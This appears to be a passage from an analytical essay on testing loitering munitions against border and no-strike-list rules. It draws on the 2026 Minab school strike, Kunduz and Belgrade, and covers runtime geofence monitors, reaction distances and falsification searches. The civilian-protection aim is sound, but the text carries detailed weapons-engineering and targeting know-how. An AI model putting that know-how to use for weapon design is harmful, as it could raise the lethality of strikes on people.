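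The reported death tolls differ less than they did at first. Iranian officials initially gave figures between 168 and 180, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* noted in March. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a fetus. The investigative outlet Drop Site News also counted at least 156 dead. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. The remaining gap is small enough that different counting rules could explain it.

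The fullest account of the cause is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which rests on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. They said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. US records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

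One US analyst did notice the changes as early as 2019, but logged a remark about them in a system with no connection to the main database that informs targeting. For seven years, the United States therefore had information that could have saved the school.

The officials said speed made things worse. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and coordinating strikes, to prepare much of the target list in minutes. Earlier staffs had needed hours. Some expected Maven to flag stale information. A Palantir spokesperson told the paper that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the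 function said it has already caught some.

No one from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams looked at the site either. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had cut its team from ten people to one. Such a review was usual but not required, and the officials did not know whether it would have revealed a problem.

Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) claims that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an interest in the story, and it attributes the claim to CNN, so the claim deserves caution. If it is true, some of the data problem was visible at the time and commanders chose to go ahead.

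It is unclear from these accounts whether the school was on the no-strike list. Under the 2015 rules, analysts have to assume that a school on a military installation is a working school until someone confirms otherwise, and give it its own outline, record and category code. If they had done this at Minab, comparing the no-strike list with the target list should have shown a school next to, or on top of, a target. So probably nobody had created the entry. But the entry may have existed and the comparison failed, or someone may have seen the conflict and overridden it. A tester would simulate each of these three faults differently.

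A commander is not excused under the law because a record was old. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission held that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

The full inquiry into the school strike remains unpublished. In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to lead it. On 13 July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon leaders meant to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest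 (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times). Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Draft defense bills in both houses of Congress contained language to force the report's release. On 22 November, *The Atlantic* still listed the reason for the strike as one of the war's unanswered questions, according to a summary by the Hezbollah channel Al-Manar (*The Atlantic accuse l'administration Trump de cacher des informations sur la guerre*).

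### Kunduz and Belgrade

Early on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings that November, and Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016.

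The hospital was on the no-strike list with the correct coordinates, which the charity had sent to the US military days before. But the crew had taken off early, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data, and a fault in the aircraft's electronics then cut off email and video. The crew's target was an insurgent-held building about 400 metres from the hospital. The coordinates they had for it led their sensors to an open field, so they picked the hospital, a large building nearby that fitted a spoken description of the target.

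A minute before firing, the crew gave headquarters the hospital's coordinates as those of the target. Staff there had the no-strike list but didn't notice the match. The hospital's entry was correct. The list should have been on the aircraft and the coordinates should have been checked against it on the ground, but neither happened.

The Belgrade case is nearly the reverse. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy and killed three people. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, explained the strike to the Chinese government that June, and CIA director George Tenet testified about it to a House committee in July.

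The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, a few hundred metres away. An officer had the street address but no coordinates, so he estimated the position by comparing house numbers on parallel streets, and the estimate fell on the embassy. Reviewers checked the target against databases that should have shown any protected building there, but the embassy had moved in 1996 and none of the databases had its current location. Satellite images showed what looked like an ordinary office block.

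There were doubts before this strike too. An intelligence officer questioned whether the building was really the arms agency, but his concern did not stop the mission. According to the official explanation, which China never accepted, the guidance worked and the bombs went to the coordinates the planners had supplied.

| Strike | Step that failed | Could software that compares target coordinates with the stored list have caught it? |
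|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Wrong coordinates for the target; no current entry for the embassy | No |
| Kunduz, 2015 | A correct list never reached the crew; headquarters missed the match | Yes |
| Minab, 2026 | An outdated military label; whether the no-strike list had an entry is unknown | Unknown |

Kunduz fits poorly with the view that the list is the weak point. A program that compared two pairs of coordinates would have caught the error that tired people missed, so the case supports exact boundaries as long as a machine checks them. Belgrade supports the view much better, because the target would have passed even a perfect check against the databases.

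The three strikes don't show how often lists are wrong. They are famous because many people died or because a great power was the victim, and nobody publishes the number of strikes that a correct list prevented. People chose all three targets, and no autonomous weapon was involved. An autonomous weapon that used the same database would inherit its errors, and probably fewer people would be in a position to question them.

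### The stored list and the true map

The site formula for the no-strike list is really two formulas, and a tester has to keep them apart.

always (impact → outside every site on the stored list)

always (impact → outside every protected site on the true map)

Software on the weapon can evaluate only the stored-list formula, because it has no access to the true map. After a real strike, investigators can sometimes evaluate the true-map formula by inspecting the site. In a simulation, the tester can evaluate both formulas at any time, because the tester placed the buildings.

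In the invented example, the munition lands 35 m east of the clinic's recorded east wall. Suppose the clinic's staff added an annex last spring that runs the whole length of that wall and extends 40 m east, and nobody updated the map. The stored-list formula still gives +35 m. The true-map formula applies the same arithmetic to the same flight and munition but gives −5 m, because the impact point is 5 m inside the annex.

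How much protection a margin offers depends on the type of error. If the stored outline has the right shape but sits up to 20 m from its true place, the stored and true scores can differ by at most 20 m, because moving a polygon cannot change its distance from any point by more than the distance it moved. A strike that scores +35 m on the stored list is then at least 15 m outside the real building. The error from a missing entry has no such limit, and it can make a strike look safer than it is. If the clinic is absent from the list, the stored score for the same impact is +610 m, the distance to the mosque, which is the next nearest site.

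Buffers compensate for some of this map error. A planner who keeps impacts 60 m from the recorded wall, to allow for blast and fragments, also keeps them 20 m from the unrecorded annex. That prevents a direct hit, but a warhead whose effects reach 45 m would still endanger everyone in the nearer part of the annex. Covering both the effects and the 40 m map error would take a buffer of 85 m.

### Putting map errors into the search

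Most simulations use one map for everything. The simulated munition avoids a clinic because the map shows it, and the tester's formula checks the impact against the same map. The munition's formula and the tester's formula are then identical, so a search program will find no difference between them, however long it runs or however it varies the wind.

To find the difference, the tester has the simulator keep the true map and make a damaged copy for the munition before each run. There are three simple ways to damage the copy, and each changes the score of the example strike differently.

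| Change to the munition's copy | Real error it imitates | Score on the stored list | Score on the true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the clinic's entry | No one nominated the site, or it has the wrong category code | +610 m | +35 m |
| Shift its outline 50 m west | Coordinates from poor imagery | +85 m | +35 m |
| Age it to last year's outline, before the annex | No one updated the record | +35 m | −5 m |

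A site's label can go out of date, just as its outline can. According to the officials, the building at Minab was in the database, but its description was years out of date. For a munition that avoids only listed sites, an outdated military label on a school has the same effect as leaving the school off the list. It may be worse, because the label can also make the school a target.

The tester then looks for runs that satisfy the stored-list formula but break the true-map formula. A run can be scored by taking the smaller of its stored score and its true score with the sign flipped, and any positive value indicates a mismatch. In the annex case the stored score is 35 and the true score is −5, so the result is +5. A program can maximize this number in the same way that it minimizes ordinary robustness.

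Map errors change which failures are easy to find. Suppose the munition attacks a truck 50 m from the clinic's recorded wall, and half its shots land within 10 m of the aimpoint. If the map is correct, a shot must miss by at least 50 m toward the building to hit it, which happens about twice in a billion strikes. With the unmapped annex in place, the truck is only 10 m from the real wall, and about 12% of strikes hit the clinic. A search that varies only wind and position error might lead testers to conclude that the clinic is safe, but one that also varies the map's age would find the failure within a handful of runs.

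An optimizer cannot work gradually toward a dropped entry, because an entry is either on the list or missing, so the tester can drop entries one at a time instead. One impact normally hits one site, so 200 sites take about 200 separate searches, and dropping entries in pairs adds little. The other case that matters is the loss of the whole list, as happened on the aircraft over Kunduz, and testing it takes one more search. A munition that starts without its list should refuse to strike, and one run will show whether it instead treats an empty list as meaning that there are no protected sites.

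The searches show which entries matter, even if it is obvious that a munition may hit a clinic deleted from its memory. Perhaps 185 of the 200 sites are so far from any likely target that a missing entry changes nothing, and 15 stand beside roads that the enemy uses. An analyst with one afternoon can then check those 15 entries against recent imagery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply similar logic by hand when they direct analysts to start by looking for protected sites around existing targets. The searches also show whether the weapon has another safeguard, such as a camera that recognizes a red cross on a roof.

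### How common are the errors?

A defender of simulated testing can reply that a bad map is one more disturbance to simulate. Testers already draw wind speeds and satellite errors from probability distributions, and they could draw missing clinics in the same way. They could then use adaptive stress testing to find which combination of disturbances, such as a map error and a gust, is most likely to end in a strike on a protected site, and so measure whether the map is the weak point.

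The reply is right about the method, but someone has to supply the probabilities. Suppose that in 1 mission out of 20 the munition finds a target so close to a protected site that only the list keeps it from striking. If the list is missing 1 entry in 100, it fails to prevent the strike about once in 2,000 missions; if it is missing 1 in 1,000, about once in 20,000. A commander who tolerates one such strike in 10,000 missions would reject the weapon on the first guess and accept it on the second, and simulation cannot establish which guess is better.

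No public data gives the error rate of no-strike lists, but a command could collect some by having analysts check 299 randomly chosen entries against new imagery or with someone on the ground. If all 299 are correct, the command can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its entries are wrong.

An audit like that checks only sites already on the list. To estimate how many are missing, the command needs a second list from another source, such as an aid organisation's register of clinics. Suppose the command lists 180 protected sites and the aid organisation lists 120, of which 108 are also on the command's list. The command's list then includes 90% of the aid organisation's sites. If it also includes 90% of all protected sites, there are about 200 in total, and about 20 are missing from the list.

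This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, and they may not be. A clinic that opened last week is likely to be missing from both, so the true number of gaps is probably higher than 20. The errors also come in clusters. If each of 200 entries independently had a 1% chance of being absent, the chance of all of them being absent at once would be 1 in 10^400. At Kunduz the whole list was absent because a crew left in a hurry. Treating entries as independent makes that failure look practically impossible, so the tester has to include lost lists, disconnected databases and unread remarks as separate events, and also guess their rates.

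Where nobody can estimate the rates, the tester can calculate how much error the weapon can tolerate. If half the shots land within 10 m of the aimpoint, 99.9% land within about 32 m. If the munition never aims closer than 50 m to a recorded wall, that leaves about 18 m for mistakes in the outline. The command can give that number to the analysts who draw the outlines, who can tell whether their imagery is good enough. This method doesn't help with a clinic that nobody recorded, because the weapon would need a tolerance of several hundred metres.

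## The view that boundaries should be enforced on board, not searched for

If a program can calculate in a simulation that a munition is about to cross the border, the munition can carry the same program and turn back. On this view, it makes little sense to look for violations in tests but leave them possible in flight. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018), in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, made a similar case for civil drones at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Engineers write a property once, check it in simulations and flight tests, and keep checking it in service, where the check can hold the aircraft to its permitted altitude, speed and location. They also argued that failures in flight often come from unforeseen events that make the designers' assumptions false, rather than from programming errors. Tests can miss these failures because they cover only the events that somebody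 thought to include.

A runtime monitor is software that checks a formula during operation and can trigger a response. Schirmer describes a common arrangement from the aviation standard F3269-21, in which a complicated component that engineers can't fully verify, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft while a much simpler monitor watches the component's inputs and outputs. When the monitor detects unsafe behaviour, it switches control to a recovery function, such as a parachute release. Engineers could use this arrangement to keep an autonomous weapon on its own side of a border without verifying its targeting software. The arrangement would also give the weapon a way to carry out the duty to terminate an engagement that leaves its limits.

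### How a geofence monitor works

DLR uses RTLola, a language for writing monitors. An RTLola program takes in streams of readings, such as positions. It calculates new streams from them and raises an alarm when a stated condition holds.

Schirmer's geofence monitor draws a line through the aircraft's last two positions. For each side of the fence, it calculates where that line and the side would meet if both were extended indefinitely. The monitor counts that point as a crossing only if the aircraft was flying toward it and flew far enough to reach it, and the point lies between the two ends of the side.

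In the invented example, the border lies 20,000 m from the west edge of the operating area and runs from 0 to 10,000 m north. Suppose the munition flies at 50 m/s and reports positions of (19,970, 4,150) and, one second later, (20,010, 4,180), in metres east and north. It has moved 40 m east and 30 m north, or 50 m in total. Its path meets the border at (20,000, 4,172.5), 37.5 m from the first position. All three conditions hold because the munition was flying east, covered more than 37.5 m, and met the border between its two ends. It crossed about 0.75 seconds after the first reading.

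Special cases are the difficult part. The general calculation uses the slope of each side, so the monitor needs a separate rule for a side with the same *x* at both ends, which has no slope. Schirmer notes that such cases make the specification much longer and harder to read. The rule as printed also misses a path exactly through a corner, because it requires the meeting point to lie strictly between the ends of a side. A tester should fly some simulated paths through the corners, and a second check of whether the weapon is inside the polygon would catch the error.

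The calculation for each side of the fence doesn't depend on the others, so a suitable chip can do them all at once. Baumeister and colleagues equipped a research helicopter with a monitor for a 12-sided fence, which ran on a chip separate from the flight computer. The monitor drew less than 2 watts at its peak and could not slow the flight software down.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) worked with the aircraft maker Volocopter on monitors for several purposes, described in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*. Their geofence monitor also uses the aircraft's speed to estimate the time left before a breach. They found that the specification could stay the same from the analysis of old flight logs through simulation and hardware tests to real flights, and only the code connecting it to each environment had to change. This supports using the same formula on board that a search program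 tries to break on a desktop computer.

A no-strike list with thousands of entries could be too slow to check this way, because the monitor would have to compare every site at every reading. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (Finkbeiner, Hirschler and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks up only nearby objects in a separate database. In a test on 1.7 million power-line poles, 190 lookups took 3 milliseconds in total with a database built for map searches and 250 seconds with an ordinary one. The ordinary database took about 1.3 seconds per lookup, in which time a munition at 50 m/s travels 66 m.

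They also let the monitor distinguish a completed lookup from a failed one, so a weapon's guard could block the strike when the database is down instead of treating the missing result as an empty no-strike list.

### Why an alarm at the fence comes too late

A monitor that only reports a crossing can't prevent it. Schirmer follows SORA, a risk assessment method for European drone operations, which addresses this with nested zones. The drone's planned route stays inside an inner zone. If the drone leaves that zone, a contingency procedure begins, such as a return to the route. If it also leaves the surrounding zone, an emergency procedure ends the flight, and the drone must fall within a buffer of empty ground beyond.

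Schirmer simulated flight terminations for three designs of cargo drone, with winds from calm to 12.4 m/s. One design was a gyrocopter, which cuts its engine and spirals down on its freely turning rotor. It had a buffer of 1,200 m, but in some runs at the strongest wind, a tailwind kept it from settling into the spiral and it came down beyond the buffer, outside its permitted ground. This happened even though the fence formula was correct and the alarm sounded. The other two designs, fixed-wing aircraft with parachutes, stayed within 400 m in every run. Schirmer suggests a larger buffer for the gyrocopter, or a ban on flying it in such wind. He found the problem through simulation, so designing an onboard guard does not remove the need to simulate.

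Larger buffers also shrink the permitted zone. In one of Schirmer's examples, widening one of two buffers from 170 to 250 m split the zone into separate pieces, leaving no route to the last waypoint. An operating area with a narrow neck could be split in the same way.

### Reaction distance

Enforcement needs a position estimate, enough time to react and a safe action. The reaction distance is how far from the boundary the response has to begin. Suppose a munition flies straight at the boundary at 50 m/s, starts turning 4 seconds after the response begins and turns in a circle of 200 m radius. It covers 50 × 4 = 200 m before turning and another 200 m toward the boundary during the turn, so the reaction distance is 400 m.

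The same arithmetic gives other distances under other conditions.

| Approach to the border | Response must begin at |
|---|---|
| Head-on, calm air | 400 m |
| Head-on, 5-second delay | 450 m |
| Head-on, tailwind of 11 m/s | about 520 m |
| At an angle of 30 degrees, calm air | about 130 m |

The tailwind has such a large effect because it carries the munition toward the border during both the delay and the turn. At an angle of 30 degrees, the munition approaches the border at only 25 m/s and doesn't have to turn as far.

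A simple guard would keep the munition 400 m from the border whatever its heading. This removes 4 of the example's 200 square kilometres and needlessly forbids flying parallel to the border at a distance of 300 m. A better guard calculates whether the munition could still turn away in time from its current position and heading.

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew such a guard on a modified F-16 fighter. At each moment, the software simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path and checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the aircraft can maintain, such as level flight. The result is essentially the robustness of an *always* formula, calculated on a predicted flight. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands,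 until the backup takes over completely.

In the example, a munition 450 m from the border and flying straight at it has a predicted margin of +50 m. At 350 m the margin is −50 m, so turning can no longer keep it from crossing the border.

The F-16 made five flights with 14 test scenarios, covering geofences, altitude limits, acceleration limits and combinations of these. The pilot sometimes tried to break the limits on purpose, and the guard enforced them every time. This is the strongest flight evidence for enforcement on board, but even if the 14 successes had been independent random trials, they would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, with 95% confidence. The supporting proof assumes that the software's model of the aircraft is right.

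A guard can also act earlier, by refusing a command. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a small drone flown inside a cage by a language model. When the drone received a target 30 m outside its fence, the command server rejected it, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. Rejecting the command stops a bad order before reaction distance matters, but checking requested destinations can't stop wind from blowing the drone across the fence.

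### Rockets that end their own flights

Space launch has the most developed form of onboard enforcement. For decades, a safety officer on the ground tracked each US rocket and could destroy it by radio if it strayed. In February 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 flew with an onboard system making that decision automatically, and other launch companies have since adopted the method.

The onboard unit takes the rocket's position and velocity from satellite and inertial sensors. It repeatedly calculates the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. It compares that point with limit lines that safety analysts drew before launch to protect populated areas. If the point crosses a line, the unit shuts down the engines or fires charges that break the rocket apart.

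A rocket's impact point can move much faster than the rocket. Suppose a rocket is 50 km up, climbing at 1,000 m/s and moving sideways at 1,500 m/s. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, it would take about 245 seconds to fall and land about 370 km away. One more second of sideways acceleration at 30 m/s² would move the landing point by 30 × 245 m, or more than 7 km. Checking only the rocket's current position against a fence would not be enough, because the rocket could still be over the launch site when its impact point was over a town.

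Rocket guards also have a rule for missing data. Safety analysts calculate how long a rocket could fly without tracking before it could endanger anyone, an interval that older US launch rules call the data loss flight time. If that time runs out without usable data, the flight ends. A munition's guard needs a similar limit on flying without usable data.

For vehicles whose failure could seriously endanger the public, the Federal Aviation Administration's launch rules require a flight safety system with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take 2,995 trials without a failure, the same number needed for the most reliable land mines. Engineers can't destroy that many rockets, so they rely on duplicate units, component tests and analysis.

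Even when an onboard system makes the right decision, the action it triggers can fail. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the automated flight termination system fired its charges, but the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up.

### When no safe action is left

A rocket usually follows a planned route over water cleared of ships and aircraft, but a loitering munition flies over people, so ending its flight may not be safe. If its engine stopped at a height of 300 m while it was flying at 50 m/s, it would fall for almost 8 seconds without air resistance and land about 390 m ahead. With the 4-second delay, the response must begin about 590 m before the border, which is farther than for a turn. The munition may also land on a house, so the guard needs to disarm the warhead and check the landing point against the no-strike list.

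Landing isn't always a solution either. Dash and colleagues point out that a drone that lands automatically when its sensors fail may come down in a dangerous place or in an attacker's hands. Both outcomes are worse for a munition with a live warhead.

Once the munition commits to a strike, the guard cannot prevent the hit. Some designs might be able to disarm the warhead during the dive, but the airframe would still strike. The guard therefore has to predict where and when the munition will hit before it allows the dive. Suppose a truck is 200 m west of the border and driving east at 10 m/s, and the dive lasts 25 seconds. A check on the truck's current position passes, but by impact the truck has driven 250 m, so a munition that follows it strikes 50 m inside the neighbouring country. The guard also has to check that the authorization will not expire during the dive.

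### Estimated and true position

An onboard guard must rely on the position that the navigation system calculates, and it can be hard to tell whether that position is right. The research helicopter's recorded path, for example, briefly crosses the geofence several times. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that flawed position estimates could be one reason, in which case some of the recorded crossings may never have happened.

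They also pushed an aircraft across an enclosed backyard by hand and recorded the speed its satellite receiver reported. The readings were off by as much as 1.5 m/s, mainly because signals bounced off the enclosure. A constant error of that size would put a position calculated from the speed readings 90 m off after a minute.

In a simulation, the tester can evaluate the border formula at both the munition's estimated position and its true position. Suppose the munition flies straight at the border, and its guard starts a turn when the estimated distance is 450 m. The turn takes 400 m, leaving a 50 m margin.

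| What goes wrong | Score on estimated position | Score on true position |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +50 m | +50 m |
| Estimate is 150 m too far from the border | +50 m | −100 m |
| Estimate is 150 m too close to the border | +50 m | +200 m |
| Response takes 6 seconds instead of 4 | −50 m | −50 m |

The formula that uses the munition's estimated position detects the slow response, but it gives the same score whichever way the estimate is wrong. Only the formula that uses the true position shows that the munition entered the neighbouring country.

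When the estimated score is negative and the true score is positive, the guard may have raised a false alarm. For example, if a munition flies parallel to the border, 300 m inside it, and its position estimate jumps 400 m toward the border for one second, the estimated score falls to −100 m while the true score stays at +300 m. A guard that acts on the first bad reading would end the flight of a munition that was well inside its limits. Schirmer recommends tolerating brief jumps that pose no hazard, but waiting for a second reading delays the response. If readings come once a second, each extra one adds 50 m to the reaction distance.

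When satellite signals become unreliable, whether from terrain, a fault or interference, navigation can continue for a while on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. Small errors grow quickly because the system adds them up twice, first into speed and then into position. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by 18 m after one minute and by about 450 m after five. A guard that used a fixed distance of 400 m would look correct on its own data while the munition crossed the border. It should instead require:

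always (estimated distance to border at least reaction distance + possible position error)

With 450 m of possible error, the munition has to turn when its estimated distance to the boundary is 850 m. The guard needs a reliable upper limit on the error and a rule that ends the mission when too little room remains.

Monitors can also look for signs that the estimate is bad. The helicopter's monitor warns when the number of satellites in view falls below nine too often. It also compares the satellite position with one calculated from the inertial sensors, and in the published excerpt it raises an alarm at a difference of 0.5 m. An accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² produces that difference in 10 seconds, so a threshold that tight would soon cause false alarms unless the comparison restarts regularly. A threshold of 50 m would be more practical, but it could miss errors of up to 50 m, which the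 guard would have to add to its margin.

Another option is to track the weapon from outside. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs via STL-Aware Adaptive Fusion*, combine radar, cameras and radio sensors to follow drones that don't report their own position. They use the estimated track to calculate robustness for no-fly zones, and predict where the drone could go over the next several steps so that the system can warn before it enters one. The estimated track also has errors, but they differ from those in the drone's own navigation. Ground tracking of this kind can stand in for true position on a test range, but in combat the commander may have no sensors near the munition.

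### Searching the guard's assumptions

The main reply to the case for enforcement is that testers still have to search for failures in a munition with a guard, but for different ones. The munition stays on its side of the border if its position error is small enough, its stored boundary matches the real one, its response starts within 4 seconds, its turn fits within 200 m and the guard is running. Any of these conditions can fail, and a search program can vary them all together. It should score each run by applying the border formula to the munition's true position.

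With the turn set to begin at 450 m, the search would soon find that a tailwind of about 5 m/s or one extra second of delay would use up the spare 50 m. Half a second of extra delay combined with a 3 m/s tailwind would also use it up, though a tester who checked each separately would have passed both.

The tester can also test the guard's own duty:

always (estimated distance below 450 m → eventually[0, 4 s] turning)

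If a munition satisfies this formula and still crosses the border, its guard worked as designed but used the wrong numbers or the wrong position. If the munition violates the formula, the guard acted late or not at all.

Schirmer's method checks the monitor's logic before any flight. Engineers write down assumptions about the monitor's inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and a tool tries to prove that the guarantees follow from the assumptions. In one example, a monitor can brake during take-off, release a parachute in flight or break off a landing. The guarantee that it never does two of these at once depends on the assumption that the aircraft always lands inside the geofence. The tool found previously unknown critical bugs in existing aviation specifications. Simple monitors are easier to verify than neural networks, but they still contain mistakes.

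During the flight, the monitor can check whether the assumptions still hold. This works for a wind limit or a satellite count, but less well for position, because a slowly growing error may produce normal readings on every sensor on board. Even the SpecGuard controllers, which Dash and colleagues trained to respect limits, prevented violations in only 87.5% of attacks on a sensor.

With a guard installed, a passing test no longer shows that the guidance software avoids the border. If the software keeps steering toward the border and the guard keeps turning the munition back, every flight still satisfies the border formula. The tester should therefore run the search both with and without the guard, and count how often the guard intervenes. If it has to act on one flight in three, the guidance is faulty, and the munition may cross the border on the first flight where the guard fails.

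## Are boundary violations the easiest engagement failures to find?

A tester with a fixed number of simulations has to decide which failures to look for first. Boundary violations are clearly the easiest to write down, because the rule fits on one line. A program can also score every flight in metres, but it is not clear that boundary violations are the easiest failures for a program to find, to confirm on a real weapon, or to recognize as serious.

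### Easiest to write down

Once someone has settled what an order forbids, checking a border rule takes only a list of coordinates and a distance calculation. Other failures take far more work to define. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested whether a small drone changes flight modes correctly, for example when a human pilot takes over mid-mission. A distance calculation can't show whether a change was correct, and a check for mission success would pass a flight in which the drone ignored the pilot's takeover and completed its mission. The team had to build a decision tree that sorts flights into passes, failures and invalid tests, which they say took a lot of time and expert knowledge.

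Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, looked for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots. Such flaws follow no common pattern and often cause no crash, so the team's system of language-model agents writes a separate test for each suspected flaw and decides case by case whether the flight log confirms it.

Rules about people are even harder to test. A simulator can label a soldier "surrendering", but someone has to decide which gestures count as surrender, and two lawyers may disagree.

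### How distance leads a search to a crossing

Suppose a munition's planned route passes 400 m inside the border, and its sideways drift follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 m. Crossing the border takes a drift of 4 standard deviations, which happens about once in 32,000 flights. A tester who simulates flights at random needs about 95,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a crossing.

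A guided search learns from the passes. Suppose the drift has two sources: one standard deviation of wind pushes the munition 60 m toward the border, and one of position error pushes it 80 m. (Together they give the 100 m, since 60² + 80² = 100².)

| Run | Wind | Position error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | +400 m |
| 2 | 1 standard deviation | none | +340 m |
| 3 | none | 1 standard deviation | +320 m |
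| 4 | 3 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations | −20 m |

After three passes, the program has determined how much each disturbance contributes, and the fourth run crosses the border. In real flights, the guidance software corrects some of the drift, so a real search would take more than four runs, but still far fewer than 95,000.

Measuring distance to the boundary helps random testing too. If the margins in 200 random flights average 400 m with a standard deviation of 100 m, the tester can estimate a crossing rate of about 1 in 32,000 without seeing a crossing. That estimate assumes the margins follow a bell curve far beyond the range of the data. An onboard guard would break this assumption because it changes the munition's flight path near the boundary.

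### What the falsification competitions found

The best public data on how many simulations a search needs comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. In its falsification category, each tool searches for behavior that violates a set of formulas about simulated machines. The organizers ask for ten trials per formula, with at most 1,500 simulations in each. None of the machines is a weapon; they include an automatic gearbox, a line of five cars following each other, and an F-16 that must not hit the ground.

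The table gives results from *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) for inputs that change in steps. Each number is the average number of simulations a tool ran in the trials where it found a violation. If a tool succeeded in fewer than ten trials, the number of successes follows in brackets.

| Rule | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | CRLFal | Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
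| Car speed always below 120 | none | none | none | 473 (8) | 31 | 31 |
| Engine speed always below 4,750 | 19 | 22 | 83 | 52 (7) | 21 | 7 |
| Gap between the last two cars always at most 40 | 16 | 9 | 33 | 39 | 5 | 18 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000, the car stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds | 157 | 270 | 131 | 108 | 34 | 154 |
| Gap always reaches 15 within 30 seconds | 12 | 11 | 84 | none | 4 | 18 |
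| Gap always reaches 8 within 30 seconds and stays there for 5 | none | none | 557 (1) | 523 (8) | 44 (8) | none |

The first three rows, which cover simple limits, don't have the lowest numbers, so simple limits were not the easiest rules to break. The two gearbox rules, on car speed and engine speed, have exactly the same form, yet random sampling broke the engine rule after about 19 runs and never broke the speed rule in 15,000. The difference comes from how much of the input space breaks each rule, which Part-X estimates at 12% to 28% for the engine rule and at most 0.06% for the speed rule.

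Violations of the nested rules also differ widely in how hard they are to find. Almost every tool quickly found a violation of the rule that the gap must reach 15 within 30 seconds. Half of them found none for the rule with a gap of 8, partly because the cars often fail to open a gap of 15 but seldom fail to open a gap of 8.

A related experiment supports this. In *Falsification and Control of CPS using the Language Set*, Abou-Mrad, Khandait and colleagues used the same five cars and a rule with the same three layers, but required a gap of 10. Their four search methods needed 7 to 13 runs on average for this rule, compared with 11 to 28 for the plain limit of 40. They also read the gap only every 10 seconds, which reduces the 5-second condition to a single reading, so the change of threshold may not explain the whole difference.

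Simple rules can be among the hardest to break. One requires the pressure in a steam condenser to stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that a tool called FReaK broke this rule in all ten trials, after about 45 runs each. FReaK builds a simplified model of the machine and calculates which input should bring it closest to a violation. It also broke the car speed rule in about 5 runs. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and no tool with a reported result broke the condenser rule that year.

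GLLMPro, another new approach, did even better on that rule. It asks a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs, and it broke the speed rule on the first simulation in all ten trials. A driver would probably have done the same by pressing the throttle to the floor and not braking. ATheNA's scoring included a hand-written hint to do this, but ATheNA never broke the rule.

The range of permitted inputs matters as much as the formula. One rule requires the gearbox to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With pedal inputs in fixed steps, random sampling found a violation in every trial after about 21 runs. With the freer choice of input shapes that the competition also allows, it found one in only one trial out of ten, after 923 runs. For a munition, the equivalent choice is whether the simulated wind may change abruptly or only gradually. A tester might make that choice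 without much thought, but it may determine whether the search succeeds.

These results are weak evidence about boundary rules as a class, because the organizers chose the limits and a looser limit is harder to break. Similarly, a search will probably find a border crossing quickly when the route runs 100 m from the border and slowly when it runs 5 km away, even though the formula is the same in both cases.

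### Geofence failures in drone autopilots

Other teams have found geofence failures in drone software since the UxAS test. Liang and colleagues manually confirmed 105 previously unknown flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, some of which let a drone enter a restricted zone. In one case the autopilot did not recheck a mission after a new no-fly zone appeared, and in another a drone became trapped between two zones.

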